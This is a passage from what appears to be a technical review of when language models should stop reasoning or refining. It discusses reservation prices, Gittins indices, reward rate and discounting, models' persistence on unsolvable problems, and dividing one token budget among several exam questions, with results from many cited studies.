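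The policy predicts how long the second batch will take from how long the first took. A slow first batch therefore lowers the score required to stop, but only because it predicts another slow batch. In simulations, the policy matched the reward of best-of-N at a lower combined cost of draws and waiting. Measuring latency helped most when latency varied widely and the first batch's latency was a good predictor of the second's.

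### Refining code when the score is visible

In self-refinement, a model revises its previous output in response to feedback, so the attempts are no longer independent. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, by Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, applies self-refinement to programming tasks. Code scores 0 if it fails its tests and up to 1 if it passes, with higher scores for using less time and memory.

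The software always keeps the best version, so the state of the decision is the best score so far, x. The next state is

x′ = min{1, max{x, q(x) + w}},

where q(x) is the average score of the next version, before limiting it to 1, and w is Gaussian noise. The objective is βx minus a cost c for each round, where β is the value of a perfect score.

To estimate q, Hammar and colleagues ran GPT Codex Mini 5.1, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and Haiku 4.5 for 10 rounds on each of 50 tasks from EffiBench, a benchmark of code efficiency. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. In the fitted models, the expected gain from another round also shrank as the current score rose.

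Because returns diminish, the same threshold applies in every round. It is the score α at which the expected gain from one more round, β(E[x′] − x), equals the round's cost, c. Below α, another round is worth its cost even if the model stops immediately afterwards. Above α, neither the next round nor any later one is worth its cost, because the best score can't fall. The threshold therefore doesn't depend on how many of the ten allowed rounds remain. If a perfect score is worth 20 cents and a round costs one cent (the average for Haiku), the model should continue as long as it expects the next round to raise the score by at least 0.05. Pandora's box with identical boxes is the special case in which the next score doesn't depend on the current one.

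Hammar and colleagues computed thresholds for each model at four values of β and tested them on 50 other tasks. In all 12 settings, the threshold rule had a higher average payoff than either fixed limits of one to six rounds or the bandit method that Sun and colleagues had used to choose thresholds for chains of thought. Some of these comparisons were easy to win because every fixed policy paid for at least one round. If a perfect score is worth only one cent, a round of Haiku costs as much as a perfect score would earn, so the model should never refine its code.

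The measurements showed diminishing returns, but the proof assumes that these hold exactly for the fitted curve. It also assumes that the score contains all the information relevant to the next round.

Other tasks have no reliable score. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised abstracts of machine-learning papers and made most of its edits in the first few rounds. The paper suggests stopping once the edits become small, but the text may still be poor at that point. *RefineBench* (2025) reports that most models stopped refining their answers after three or four turns, although the answers were still inadequate. Stopping may still have been sensible, because self-refinement changed most models' scores in science and mathematics by only −1.2 to +2.5 points.

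### When difficulty is hidden

Suppose the current score is 0.5 and there are two equally common kinds of task. In one, each round has a 40% chance of raising the score to 1. In the other, the model can't improve the code. The model isn't told which kind it faces. A perfect score is worth 1, and each round subtracts 0.05 from the payoff.

The first round has an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, so it is worthwhile. If it fails, the chance that the task is improvable falls to 38%, and the next round's expected gain falls to 0.075. The expected gain is 0.053 after two failures and 0.036 after three, so the model should stop after the third. A single threshold on the score can't produce this behavior, because the score stays at 0.5 throughout.

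Researchers could use the recorded EffiBench runs to test whether this matters for real code. They could compare tasks with the same current score and check whether those with several failed rounds improve less in the next round. If they do, the threshold should fall as failures accumulate.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar problem when the distribution of scores for a prompt is unknown. *BEACON* starts with no information about the average score or the spread, and updates its estimates after every draw. It tends to continue when scores vary widely and to stop when the best one is far above the average. It stops more readily as it approaches its maximum number of draws. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.0% with *BEACON*, using 6.5 draws on average, compared with 55.2% for best-of-N with 32 draws.

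Kalayci and colleagues instead estimate the reservation price from the scores so far and stop when the best score exceeds an upper confidence bound on it. The bound is loose at first and tightens with more draws, so the required score tends to fall even though the true reservation price is constant. Across 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models, the method needed 15–35% fewer draws than best-of-N to reach the same reward-model score. By this measure, an answer with an error that the reward model misses would count as good.

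### Forecasting inside a chain of thought

A partial chain of thought has no score, and how accuracy changes with length depends on the question. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on easy mathematics problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while hard problems benefited from up to about 8,000. A stopping rule therefore needs a separate forecast for each question, and preferably for each point in the chain.

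In *Re-FORC*, Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) leave the reasoning model unchanged and train a small forecaster on its internal activations. The forecaster estimates ψ(t), the chance that the model will answer correctly after *t* more thinking tokens, for *t* from 0 to 8,192 in steps of 512. To train it, they cut recorded reasoning chains at regular intervals and sample answers at each cut. An answer sampled at 3,072 tokens can serve as a target for forecasts made at any earlier cut, so they don't need to generate new continuations for every forecast.

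The objective is the reward of the best answer minus a price λ for each token. If *t* more tokens lead to a right answer with probability ψ(t), the reservation price g solves ψ(t)(1 − g) = λt, so

g = 1 − λt/ψ(t).

Re-FORC uses the length *t* that maximizes g, and stops when g falls below the reward of the best answer so far. This g approximates a Gittins index, which extends the reservation price to options one can pursue in stages.

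Suppose the price is 0.05 per thousand tokens, and the forecast chance of a right answer is 30% after 1,000 more tokens, 70% after 2,000 and 80% after 4,000. The values of g are then 0.83, 0.86 and 0.75. The index is the largest of these, 0.86, and the model should continue if its best answer is worth less than that. Because the index is taken over every length, the model can continue through a flat stretch of the accuracy curve to reach a steep one.

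The index also ranks alternatives, such as different models or several unfinished chains. Suppose a small model costs 0.02 and is right half the time, and a large one costs 0.10 and is right 80% of the time. Their indices are 0.96 and 0.875, so the small model should go first. If their errors are independent and a checker can recognize a right answer, this order earns 0.83 on average, and the reverse order earns 0.80.

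The checker matters because the formula for g assumes that the old answer remains available if the new one is wrong. In an unchecked chain, the new answer replaces the old one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right both now and after another 1,000 tokens, those tokens gain nothing, but the formula gives an expected gain of 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24, which favors continuing. For a single chain, it is better to subtract the current answer's chance of being right from the final answer's, as Zhou and colleagues do in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. A higher λ can partly compensate for the overestimate because it makes the rule stop sooner.

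Zabounidis and colleagues tested Re-FORC on MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, another American mathematics competition. With Qwen3-4B, it needed 26% less computation than fixed token limits, and 21% less than a confidence threshold, to reach the same accuracy. At equal computation, it was up to about 4 points more accurate than fixed limits for each of the three models tested. When it could switch between the three models, its peak accuracy was 1.7 points higher than that of the largest model alone.

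It also worked well for dividing tokens among several attempts at the same question. On the three competition sets, its peak accuracy was 7.5 to 13.9 points above the best version of the confidence method, depending on the model. But with up to about 25,000 tokens per question, finishing one chain before considering another worked better than switching between partial chains.

As λ rose, the rule used a smaller share of its tokens on the hardest problems, as the theory predicts when further thought is unlikely to help. But the forecaster was sometimes overconfident and kept the model thinking when it should have stopped.

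Forecasting whether further thinking will make an answer worse has been less useful. Zhou and colleagues trained a critic to stop reasoning chains based on this forecast. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the critic cut token use by 7% but lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 74.5%. Further thinking rarely turned a right answer wrong in their data, so the critic had few good opportunities to stop.

A complete forecast should include the remaining length as well as the chance of success, because a model may finish long before it reaches its token limit. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) predicts the two together without extra model computation. *OS-Pruner* learns its stopping policy directly, without an explicit forecast. When the token penalty was low from the start of training, the policy learned to continue almost to the end of every chain. Starting with a higher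 penalty and lowering it in stages solved the problem.

### Agents that think before each action

An agent may have to decide how long to think dozens of times during one task. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) introduces StreamStop to make this decision. Every 16 tokens, a small language model reads the reasoning so far, and a trained classifier on top of it decides whether the agent should act. StreamStop needs only the text, so it can work with models whose internal activations and token probabilities are unavailable.

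For training, Oh and Lee recorded the action the agent would take at each checkpoint and compared it with the action it took after full reasoning. Stopping at checkpoint *t* earns γᵗ if the two actions match and 0 otherwise, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the probabilities of a match at checkpoints t₁ and t₂, waiting until the later one is worthwhile when

(log ρ₂ − log ρ₁) / (t₂ − t₁) ≥ −log γ.

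The logarithm of agreement must therefore rise by at least −log γ per checkpoint. With γ = 0.99, agreement must grow by about 1% of its current value every 16 tokens, for example from 50% to 50.5% or from 90% to 90.9%. This is a steep discount, because an action that takes another 1,000 tokens keeps only 53% of its value.

The table shows results for WebShop, where agents buy products that match a description, and ScienceWorld, where they carry out simulated science tasks. Gemini's own reasoning is hidden, so its tokens in the table are from a written plan.

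| Task and model | Success, full thinking | Tokens per episode | Success, StreamStop (γ = 0.99) | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 5,945 | 42.8% | 3,464 |
| WebShop, Nemotron-3-Nano | 34.5% | 5,374 | 36.3% | 3,263 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 52.1% | 45,380 | 49.2% | 21,665 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.1% | 10,980 | 46.1% | 8,977 |

On WebShop with Qwen3.8, StreamStop used 42% fewer tokens with almost the same success rate. A fixed limit that used nearly as many tokens as StreamStop succeeded in only 39.0% of episodes, which suggests that choosing when to stop helped. But on ScienceWorld with the same model, a fixed limit reached 50.1% success with 12,562 tokens, and the extra tokens StreamStop used did not improve on that.

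Like Wu and colleagues' thought calibration, StreamStop targets agreement with full reasoning rather than correctness. Even with full thinking, Qwen3.8 failed in more than half of its WebShop episodes, and an early action that improves on the final one gets no credit under this objective. Suppose the early and final actions differ in 20% of cases, and each is right equally often in those cases. Further thinking then raises agreement from 80% to 100% without improving accuracy. Oh and Lee reduce the risk of copying mistakes by training only on decisions from successful episodes, though a successful episode can still contain poor actions.

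### Discounting compared with reward rate

For each unit of time, a discount multiplies the value of an answer by a constant factor, whereas a price subtracts a constant amount. The next table applies a discount of 0.9 per thousand tokens to the invented accuracy curve from the opening section, where the overhead was 2 thousand tokens.

| Thinking (thousand tokens) | Accuracy | Reward rate per thousand | Discounted accuracy |
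|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.540 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.164 | 0.598 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.142 | 0.558 |

The best stopping point moves from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The second thousand tokens multiply accuracy by 1.25, more than the 1/0.9 = 1.11 needed to offset the discount, but the third thousand multiply it by only 1.09. Both calculations use the same accuracy curve, so the choice of objective can matter as much as the model of how evidence arrives.

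The two answers differ mainly because the discounted calculation leaves out later questions. Suppose the model faces an endless queue of similar questions under the same discount. If it thinks for *t* thousand tokens on each and reaches accuracy A, the total discounted reward is A × 0.9ᵗ / (1 − 0.9ᵗ⁺²). The total is 1.99 for 1 thousand tokens and 1.77 for 2 thousand, so the best stopping point moves back to 1 thousand. As the discount factor approaches 1, maximizing this total becomes the same as maximizing reward rate.

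Discounting a single answer makes sense if the answer might become useless while the model is thinking. A discount factor of 0.9 per thousand tokens is equivalent to a 10% chance of the answer becoming useless during each thousand. Zabounidis and colleagues give the example of an agent that must decide whether a fruit is edible before it spoils. An operator with a long queue has a different problem, because time spent thinking about one question delays the next answer even if the current one keeps its full value.

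A discount and a fixed penalty also differ on difficult questions. If every accuracy in the table were halved, the best stopping point under the discount would still be 2,000 tokens, because the ratios between them would be unchanged. Under a fixed penalty of 0.20 per thousand tokens, the model should then answer at once.

The difference is greatest when the model has no useful guess. In the jump model, a constant penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens made giving up worthwhile after about 6,900 tokens without a solution. Under a discount that ignores later questions, the model should never give up, however unlikely a solution has become, because giving up earns nothing and continuing always has some chance of success.

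## Hard and unsolvable problems and whether models give up

A model that maximizes its reward rate should soon abandon a problem it has almost no chance of solving, but persist with a hard one that it can probably solve. In both cases the model may write thousands of tokens without reaching an answer, so we can learn little from the length of a chain of thought unless we also know how likely the model was to solve the problem if it continued.

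### Harder problems draw longer chains

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared people's response times with the number of tokens models wrote on the same problems. Of the seven types of problem, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and visual puzzles took the most, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Within each type, models also wrote more tokens on the problems that took people longer. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025).

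*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) finds that the match holds after accounting for item length, so it isn't just because longer questions take longer to read. But a model can do well without this match. In *m2sv* (2026), which tests whether models can match maps to street views, Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer chains on items that took people longer. Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen models wrote chains of nearly constant length, although fine-tuning had made them more accurate.

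Almost any stopping rule would produce such correlations. The reward-rate rule differs only in predicting that thinking time falls again on hopeless problems, and a correlation across mostly solvable problems hardly tests that prediction.

### Successful and failed attempts at the same problem

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed the data from de Varda and colleagues to see whether successful attempts at a problem take longer than failed ones. The analysis fits the regression

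log t = α + βc + β_M(c × M) + agent effect + problem effect,

where t is response time or chain length, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and M is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The problem effect removes differences in difficulty that people and models share. β is then the gap between successful and failed human attempts, and the interaction β_M is the difference between the models' gap and the human one.

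The main test used 400 visual puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. It compared 4,091 human attempts with 1,637 attempts by six open-weight reasoning models. The ratio of the duration of successful attempts to that of failed attempts was about half as large for models as for people (interaction −0.66 log units, 95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). Four alternative specifications gave interaction estimates from −0.66 to −0.94.

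The table converts the gaps into percentages. The human and model columns come from separate fits, and the interaction comes from a joint fit.

| Task | Successful human attempts, compared with failed ones | Successful model chains, compared with failed ones | Interaction (log units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 27% longer | 24% shorter | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer | 28% shorter | −0.41 |
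| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer | −0.97 |

The intuitive-reasoning task asks for physical and social inferences from short stories. The interaction for this task is statistically significant, but the human gap alone is not.

On relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both humans and models when the two groups were fitted separately. In the joint fit, which uses only the 58 problems common to both groups, the models' failed attempts were longer. It's unclear whether they really were, because the joint fit estimates each problem's difficulty mainly from the far more numerous human data, and each model made only five to eight errors on this task.

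Some people seem to have given up on the visual puzzles while others kept working. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Successful attempts were 38% longer than failed ones on the hardest puzzles, but only 14% longer on the easiest. People dropping puzzles when they saw no progress could explain both findings. But the data don't identify the participants, so it's also possible that motivated people spend longer on every puzzle and solve more of them. That would make successful attempts longer even if nobody judged any puzzle to be hopeless.

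The model data have a similar weakness. They contain only one answer per model for each problem, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. If a puzzle happens to suit one model, that model may solve it quickly, while the others write longer chains and fail because the puzzle is harder for them.

Comparing one model's repeated attempts at the same problem holds difficulty constant. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. Wrong answers were longer than right answers to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. Answers cut off at the token limit probably don't explain the whole gap, since *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern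 well below the limit in nearly all the models it examined.

### Long failures can be optimal

Wrong answers after long reasoning are consistent with the reward-rate rule. If the confidence threshold for stopping falls with time, slower answers are less accurate, even across repeated attempts at the same problem. A model that follows the rule perfectly can therefore make most of its errors late.

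In the jump model, the best policy is to give up after about 6,900 tokens. Under this policy, successful chains average 1,800 tokens and failed ones 5,600, because most failures are searches that reached the giving-up time. Some of that difference comes from mixing solvable and unsolvable questions, but on repeated attempts at one solvable question, failed chains would still average 3,000 tokens, compared with 1,800 for successful ones.

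A model that persisted until a limit of 32,000 tokens would also have long failures. They would be much longer, but we can't tell how long is too long just by comparing the lengths of right and wrong chains.

The human pattern doesn't confirm the rule either. Quick failures may come from good judgment that a puzzle is hopeless or from a lack of interest. People can also persist too long. *Conditions under which college students cease learning* describes a "labor-in-vain effect", in which learners spend a lot of time on very difficult items and gain little.

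### Telling a falling threshold from persistence

A model merely persists when it continues even though its prospects have worsened. One way to distinguish this from a falling threshold is to compare unfinished chains with the same confidence after different amounts of thinking.

For example, an experimenter could compare chains at 70% confidence after 2,000 tokens with chains at 70% after 10,000, and measure what fraction of each group stops within the next 500 tokens. The fraction should be higher for the late chains if the threshold falls, but not if the model persists regardless of time. The experimenter would have to correct for overconfidence separately at each length, and to use questions on which confidence stays at intermediate levels for a while instead of jumping.

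The Diminishing Criterion Model is a similar theory in psychology about how people decide when to stop. *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* (Ackerman, Binah-Pollak and Lauterman, 2023) explains that the model combines a falling confidence threshold with a limit on the time a person will spend on one problem. People should be less confident in their answers the longer they take, until they reach the time limit and give whatever answer they have. A time limit alone would instead produce a cluster of unconfident answers at the limit.

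Ackerman and colleagues applied the model to people from China, Israel and Western countries who had to identify the missing piece in geometric puzzles. The Chinese students spent the most time and solved the most puzzles, but solved the fewest per minute. Their approach might suit someone maximizing accuracy but would not suit someone maximizing reward rate.

Changing the token penalty would be another useful test. In the jump model, a higher penalty makes the giving-up time earlier but doesn't affect chains that would have found an answer before then. A model following the rule should therefore shorten its long, unsuccessful searches and leave its short, successful ones unchanged, whereas a model that merely writes more tersely would shorten all its chains.

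Neither test shows whether the extra thinking was worthwhile. To find out, Wang proposes having the same model attempt the same problem repeatedly with randomly assigned token budgets. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, even a policy with many long failures could be good. If accuracy levels off while the chains keep growing, the extra tokens are wasted.

### How much thinking is useful

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou and colleagues varied the budget this way, but they didn't assign it at random. Accuracy peaked much later on hard mathematics problems than on easy ones, so more thinking can be worthwhile on harder problems as long as the model can solve them.

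Zhou and colleagues also report that, after 7,000 tokens, answers to the AIME problems changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. But their counts don't agree with the accuracy figures. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they list 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, yet accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.9%. The counts are therefore weak evidence that long thinking does harm.

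The models could often solve even the hard problems in these experiments. On problems a model can't solve, the useful length of thinking should fall, and some models do write less. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini puzzles of increasing complexity. Their thinking grew longer up to a level of complexity that depended on the model, then became shorter, although plenty of tokens remained. The paper treats this decline as a limitation of the models. The reward-rate rule recommends a decline of this kind, but the models may have fallen back on a short, unsuccessful method rather than stopped because more tokens had little value.

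Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, tested stronger models on 113 research problems, most of them unsolved. They rated the unsolved ones from level 1, which known techniques could probably solve, to level 3, where a solution would be a major breakthrough. GPT-5.4 Pro's average output fell by 47%, from 51,200 tokens at level 1 to 26,900 at level 3. Four other models wrote 10–18% less at level 3 than at level 1, while Kimi K2.6 wrote 19% more. The three open-weight models whose reasoning was visible also switched approaches more often on the hardest problems. The paper attributes this to models giving up on individual lines of reasoning sooner.

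The models rarely give up early. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 73,900 tokens on average at level 3, compared with 43,800 in runs that ended with a right answer. Of the six models with figures for each level, only GPT-5.4 Pro wrote less at level 3 than in its average successful run. The ratings are subjective, so part of the difference between levels may reflect the kinds of problem each level contains.

Long searches may still make sense if solving an open problem is worth much more than answering an examination question. In the jump model, a search is worth starting only if the problem has more than an 11% chance of being solvable. If a solution is worth 100 times as much, a chance of 0.11% is enough. On a benchmark that gives every problem equal credit, the same search would be a poor use of tokens.

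Some chains don't stop even when the stakes are low. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gave models counting tasks too large for them to do reliably. The median chain had about 2,100 tokens if the answer was right and 2,700 if it was wrong. Chains with no answer had a median of 6,400 tokens, and nearly all ended at the token limit.

### Questions that have no answer

Questions that lack necessary information test whether models give up more clearly than unsolved problems do, because no amount of thinking will answer them. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, tested 12 reasoning models on mathematics questions, some of which were missing information needed to solve them. On four sets of ill-posed questions, the models declined to answer only 0.5–9% of the time. Telling them to answer only if they were confident, or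 to criticize unreasonable questions, raised this share to 12–15% on one set and made little difference on the others.

The models' chains often contained signs that a question was ill-posed, even when the final answer didn't. Xie and colleagues compiled 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that were typical of chains on ill-posed questions. They then developed two stopping rules that can be calibrated using only chains on well-posed questions.

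One rule compares how often the phrases appear with how often they appear on well-posed questions. If the average gap between them there is μ tokens, with standard deviation σ, and the current chain has N phrases after t tokens, the test statistic is

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³).

Suppose μ and σ are both 400 tokens. After 4,000 tokens, we expect 10 phrases, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. A chain with 20 phrases would be 3.2 standard deviations above the average, which is strong evidence that something is wrong with the question. The rule raises its threshold to allow for repeated checks, but the correction is approximate.

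The other rule divides the number of phrases by the number of tokens at each check and records the highest ratio for every calibration chain. It uses these values to set the threshold so that the ratio for a new well-posed question has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding it, provided the question resembles those used for calibration.

Xie and colleagues calibrated all the rules on grade-school arithmetic and tested them on four benchmarks, three of which had different kinds of questions. The table gives the range across these benchmarks.

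| Stopping rule | Well-posed questions stopped early | Ill-posed questions stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length limit | 0.6–20.7% | 8.6–61.5% |
| DEER's confidence score | 2.1–20.2% | 18.9–62.3% |
| Frequency of phrases | 0.8–3.8% | 46.8–71.2% |
| Highest density of phrases | 2.6–5.5% | 48.7–75.3% |

The length limit performed badly because normal chain lengths varied greatly between benchmarks, and some models didn't write more on ill-posed questions. The words in a chain can therefore indicate that a question is hopeless much better than elapsed time can.

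The phrase-based rules reduced token use on ill-posed questions by 38–70%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common such questions are. If 100 of 1,000 questions were ill-posed and the density rule performed as it did on its best benchmark, it would save the equivalent of 70 full chains on the ill-posed questions, but the model would also have its reasoning cut short on 24 well-posed ones. If a full chain has 5,000 tokens and a thousand tokens are worth 0.05 right answers, the tokens saved are worth about 18 right answers, plus up to 6 from the well-posed questions. This total roughly matches the loss if the model would have answered all 24 correctly. The rule has a clearer advantage if ill-posed questions are more common or if made-up answers do harm.

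### What effort settings change

Some models have an effort setting meant to control how much they think. If a lower setting increased the penalty on each token in the model's decision to stop, it should mainly shorten searches that are unlikely to succeed. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) examined whether effort affects how closely chain length matches human response time. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of problem from de Varda and colleagues' data, leaving out the visual puzzles.

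Across the six kinds of problem, the correlation between average chain length and average human time hardly changed with effort. It was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Chain length also tracked finer differences in difficulty. Harder arithmetic problems, such as those with more numbers to add, produced longer chains in 47 of 48 comparisons.

Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how models divide their tokens between problems, while the effort setting acts as an upper limit. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, chains of thought were about equally long at low and high effort. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive about whether effort affects the match.

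High effort could double the length of every chain without changing the ranking of problems or the correlation between the logarithms. To learn whether effort changes the stopping rule, researchers would have to compare its effects on promising and hopeless searches, but the easy reasoning tasks in this experiment produce few hopeless ones.

Training can change the match with human times much more. Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment that trained smaller models to imitate a reasoning model's chains. The average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 in the original models to 0.34 in the imitators, though they still wrote long chains.

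### What makes a model stop

*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* provides the main evidence that models have some ability to stop at the right time. It introduces a search method called SAGE, which develops several chains of reasoning at once and keeps those with the highest average log probability per token. With an early version that searched token by token, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 92% of 100 mathematics problems using an average of 2,213 thinking tokens, compared with 84% and 3,126 tokens under ordinary sampling. In the chains the search favored, the end-of-thinking marker usually ranked first when it was among the candidate tokens.

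When the search instead kept chains based only on the probability of their latest token, accuracy fell to 79%. The model's probabilities for whole chains therefore seem to contain information about good stopping points that sampling one token at a time can miss. But total work falls by less than chain length, because the search has to develop several chains. The model could also solve most of these problems, so the experiment shows that it can recognize a finished solution, but not that it can recognize a hopeless attempt.

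Training can teach a model to show this behavior under ordinary sampling. When SAGE supplied two of every eight practice solutions during reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's answers on MATH-500 shrank from 5,640 tokens to 2,753, while accuracy stayed at 94.4%. On AIME 2025, they shrank from 18,342 tokens to 9,183, and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.0%. The same training without SAGE also shortened answers, but by less.

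A model may partly determine how long it will think before it starts. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a linear probe could predict the number of thinking tokens from a model's activations on the question alone. Strengthening or weakening certain directions in those activations changed the length, possibly by changing the probability of the marker that ends thinking. A length planned in advance can reflect how hard a question looks, but not what the model discovers while thinking.

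The closing marker's rank among all possible next tokens also depends on what the model has just written. In *SyncThink* (2026), the marker stayed between about 100th and 1,000th while the model was checking and revising its work, then rose to first as the model reached its conclusion.

In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, stating the final answer strongly triggers the end of thinking. Inserting the model's own final answer partway through a chain, after the model had done enough work to determine it, made the end-of-thinking marker the most probable next token in 94% of cases. The same sentence with a different number did so in only 8%. A few layers near the end of the network contribute most of the marker's score, and they appear to detect whether the stated answer matches one the model has already computed. Disabling four of these layers left the model unable to stop thinking, though its reasoning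 remained coherent.

If larger models work in a similar way, a chain that never reaches an answer lacks the usual trigger for stopping. This could explain why the counting chains without an answer ran to the token limit. To give up before the limit, a model would need to learn to stop thinking when it is unlikely to find an answer, for example through training that rewards admitting failure early more than using the whole budget and failing.

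## Several questions sharing one token budget

When a model answers questions one at a time, its prompt doesn't include the other questions that could have used its tokens. If the prompt instead contains several questions with one shared token budget, the opportunity cost becomes explicit, because every token used on the first question is unavailable for the rest.

### Exams with a single budget

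In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave such exams to seven reasoning models. They ran five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters themselves, and also tested DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with the point value printed beside each one. The prompt stated the token budget and the goal of maximizing the total score. The models could skip questions or take them in any order. They wrote one chain of thought for the whole exam, up to the budget, then gave their answers in a separate turn that didn't count towards it.

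Fan and colleagues split each chain at the question labels to see how many tokens went to each question. They counted a question as attempted if it received at least 200 tokens or came up in at least two separate passages.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of tokens with position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Correlation of tokens with difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
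| Correlation of tokens with point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Questions attempted, five open models | 80% | 61% | 40% |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. This is reasonable if all questions carry the same points and the model can't tell which are hard. In that case, any order is as good as another, and the last questions get fewer tokens because the budget runs out. Attempting only some of the questions can be sensible too, since a few finished solutions earn more than many unfinished ones. Ignoring the point values is harder to justify, as they ranged from 1 to 15 in the exams used to test this.

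Fan and colleagues also compared the models' choices with a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable set of items into a limited space. They gave each model every question separately, with a limit of 40,960 tokens per question, and recorded how many it used. A question's value density is its points divided by the tokens used, or zero if the model got it wrong.

On ten-question exams with random point values and the easiest questions first, the overlap between the questions the model attempted and the same number of highest-density questions was 59%, the same as random selection would give. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. Questions that the model had failed to solve on its own took up 32% of the tokens.

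No real policy could reach an overlap of 100%, because the number of tokens a question will take is unknown until the model tries it. The definition of an attempt may also lower the overlap slightly, because it leaves out questions solved in under 200 tokens, which have some of the highest densities. But a model that merely favored questions with more points should still have done better than chance.

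Asking the five open models to plan their token use raised coverage on the 20-question exams from 40% to 54%. The correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so the models spread their tokens more evenly without directing them to the more valuable questions.

Question order mattered most for the two DeepSeek-V4 models. When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, they scored 16 and 19 percentage points lower than on the same questions in the opposite order. Most of the other models scored about the same in both orders.

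Fan and colleagues also tried a simpler method, giving each question its own prompt and an equal share of the budget. With 5 questions, the models scored 2.6 points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. With 20, all seven scored lower when they divided it themselves, by an average of 5.0 points. Some of this loss may come from keeping 20 questions apart in one reasoning chain.

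Results were similar when four of the models had to predict the output of short Python functions. They took the questions almost exactly in order, and the correlation between tokens and points was about 0.02. On 20-question exams they attempted only 21–23% of the questions, which was reasonable because the budget of 3,000 tokens was only about three times what a typical question needed. The planning prompt changed coverage by at most four percentage points, probably because there were so few tokens to spread across questions.

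### One price for every question

Let Aᵢ(t) be the chance of answering question i correctly after t tokens, and let vᵢ be the points that question is worth. The best division of a budget of B tokens is the set of token counts tᵢ that maximizes the expected score, Σ vᵢAᵢ(tᵢ), with Σ tᵢ ≤ B.

Suppose the last token spent on one question adds less to the expected score than another token would add elsewhere. Moving that token then raises the score. In the best allocation no such move can help, so

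vᵢAᵢ′(tᵢ) = λ for every question that gets tokens, and

vᵢAᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every question that gets none.

Here Aᵢ′ is the rate at which accuracy rises with tokens, and λ is the shadow price, the number of points that one more token of budget would add. λ sets the threshold for stopping, as the best reward rate ρ does for an endless queue. Given λ, a model can decide when to stop on each question separately.

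The next table gives an invented example. Accuracy on each question rises towards 90% along a curve that flattens exponentially. The slow questions need four times as many tokens as the quick one to reach the same accuracy.

| Question | Points | Tokens from a budget of 6,000 | Tokens from a budget of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 2,300 | 3,300 |
| Slow | 10 | 3,700 | 7,600 |
| Slow | 2 | 0 | 1,100 |
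| Shadow price (points per thousand tokens) | | 0.89 | 0.34 |

With 6,000 tokens, the two-point question gets none because even its first tokens would add only 0.45 points per thousand. The expected score is 13.5 points, compared with 12.0 for an equal split. The two slow questions differ only in their points, but one gets 3,700 tokens and the other gets none. A model that followed the rule would therefore have shown a clear correlation between tokens and points in the exams.

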